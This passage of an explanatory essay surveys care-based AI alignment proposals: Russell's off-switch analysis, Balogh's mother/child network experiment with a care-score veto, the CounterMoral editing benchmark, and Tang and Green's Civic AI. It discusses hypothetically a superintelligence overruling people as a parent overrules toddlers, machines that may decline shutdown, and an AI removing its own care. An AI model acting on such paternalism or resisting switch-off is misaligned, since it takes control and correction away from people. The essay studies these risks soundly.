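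In a 2017 paper, Russell, Anca Dragan and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion. A machine's reason to accept being switched off depends on its own uncertainty and on how well people can judge what is good for them. Russell's robot can therefore come to act like an overbearing mother. Parents overrule toddlers because they are confident and toddlers have poor judgement, and a superintelligence might see its relationship to us in the same way.

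Russell's design still has an important advantage over Hinton's, because its makers have time to find their mistakes while the machine is unsure. The design is also closer to what Noddings and Tronto mean by care, because it takes account of how people respond. Rousse's account of care raises a deeper difficulty, since he denies that values are fixed things that a machine could find. People work out what matters to them by making promises, arguing and changing their minds. If a robot predicted what the old man would want and supplied it at once, he might never do the thinking that would have led him to want something else.

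Russell shares the worry that people will grow passive, which he calls "enfeeblement", and imagines humanity as passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse suggests judging AI systems by whether they leave people room to notice what matters, put it into words, commit themselves and coordinate with others. He offers these criteria as principles for designers and doesn't report any test of them.

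### Attempts to build care into AI

When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether anyone had begun work on his proposal, he said, "Not really." Balogh (2026) quotes this answer in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* and describes a small working version of the proposal, which starts from the idea that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother.

In Balogh's simulated world, a few people become thirsty and ask for water, which may be clean or poisoned. A "child" network can serve them or earn rewards from a task of its own. While it is learning, a "mother" network stops its harmful choices and trains it to make the same judgements itself. The child gives every possible action a care score:

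care score = 1 − the smallest harm it can still guarantee not to exceed

Poisoning someone counts as a harm of 1 and missing a request as 0.8. Suppose the water is poisoned and only two steps remain before a request expires. Serving the poisoned water scores 0. If the child does its own task first, nobody is harmed immediately, but there will not be time to replace the water and serve it, so this scores 0.2. Replacing the water straight away scores 1. If any actions score at least 0.5, the child may choose only from those, so it has to replace the water however rewarding its own task is.

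After the mother network was gone, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. In a second experiment, they had to prepare something to say to a person, and they completed 270 episodes without using a harmful word. When Balogh removed the ability to look ahead, the child network could again miss requests it might have met.

In one failed attempt, a mother network trained mainly on what the child was already doing had an error of about one in a million on that behaviour, but 13–27% across all possible situations and actions. Balogh corrected this by also training it on actions the child had not chosen. A caring AI could similarly look perfect in ordinary use while having learned little about emergencies.

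Balogh also proved that multiplying an action's reward by a positive care factor is not enough, because a sufficiently large reward outweighs it. A fixed penalty works only if it is large enough and the rewards have a limit, and the coffee robot's designers had the same difficulty with their penalty. Balogh therefore used the care score as a veto. This is sensible, but it means that the child behaves well because of a control that no reward can override.

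The experiment tested a system far simpler than a superintelligence. Balogh fixed the list of harms in advance, the measure had to distinguish only 27 kinds of situation and action, and no experiment tested whether a less capable mother could raise a more capable child. The most important part of Hinton's argument is that the child would choose to keep its care if it could remove it, and there is no general proof of this.

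*CounterMoral* (2026) is a benchmark for techniques that edit a language model's moral judgements, including judgements based on care ethics. One proposed edit changes the model's judgement of making a list of special dates from "thoughtfulness" to "redundancy", which suggests that people who can add care to a model may also be able to remove it. The benchmark can show whether an edit changes how a model describes an action, but Tronto would also want to know whether the model recognises that someone needs help.

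*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) argues that morality began with mammals' care for their young, and that superintelligence should develop empathy and a sense of self instead of relying on human feedback. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that AI could acquire a lasting disposition to care for humanity if its evolution is similar enough to ours. This condition is hard to meet because human babies depended on adults for survival throughout our evolution, while AI systems have no young to raise.

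The most developed proposal based directly on Tronto's work is Civic AI, by Tang and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green. Accelerating AI Ethics' *6-Pack of Care* lists its principles as attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. *Civic AI* proposes many small systems that the communities living with them can own, inspect, correct and switch off.

Tang's main example comes from Taiwan, where citizens used AI to help them agree on a response to online advertisements in which scammers impersonated other people. Tang (2026) reports that 85% of participants endorsed the main recommendations, that the others said they could live with them, and that the number of such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Tang credits letting people be heard rather than a better filter. However, enforcement of the new rules may have caused much of the drop, and without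 a comparison nobody can tell how much the deliberation contributed. The result also does not show that a machine can learn to care, because the AI was used to help people reach a decision.

*Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, by Green's colleagues at the Institute for Ethics in AI, presents the approach as a complement to technical safeguards, which it treats as indispensable. This is right, because a community that can switch off its own AI would still have no protection from a superintelligence that somebody else had built.
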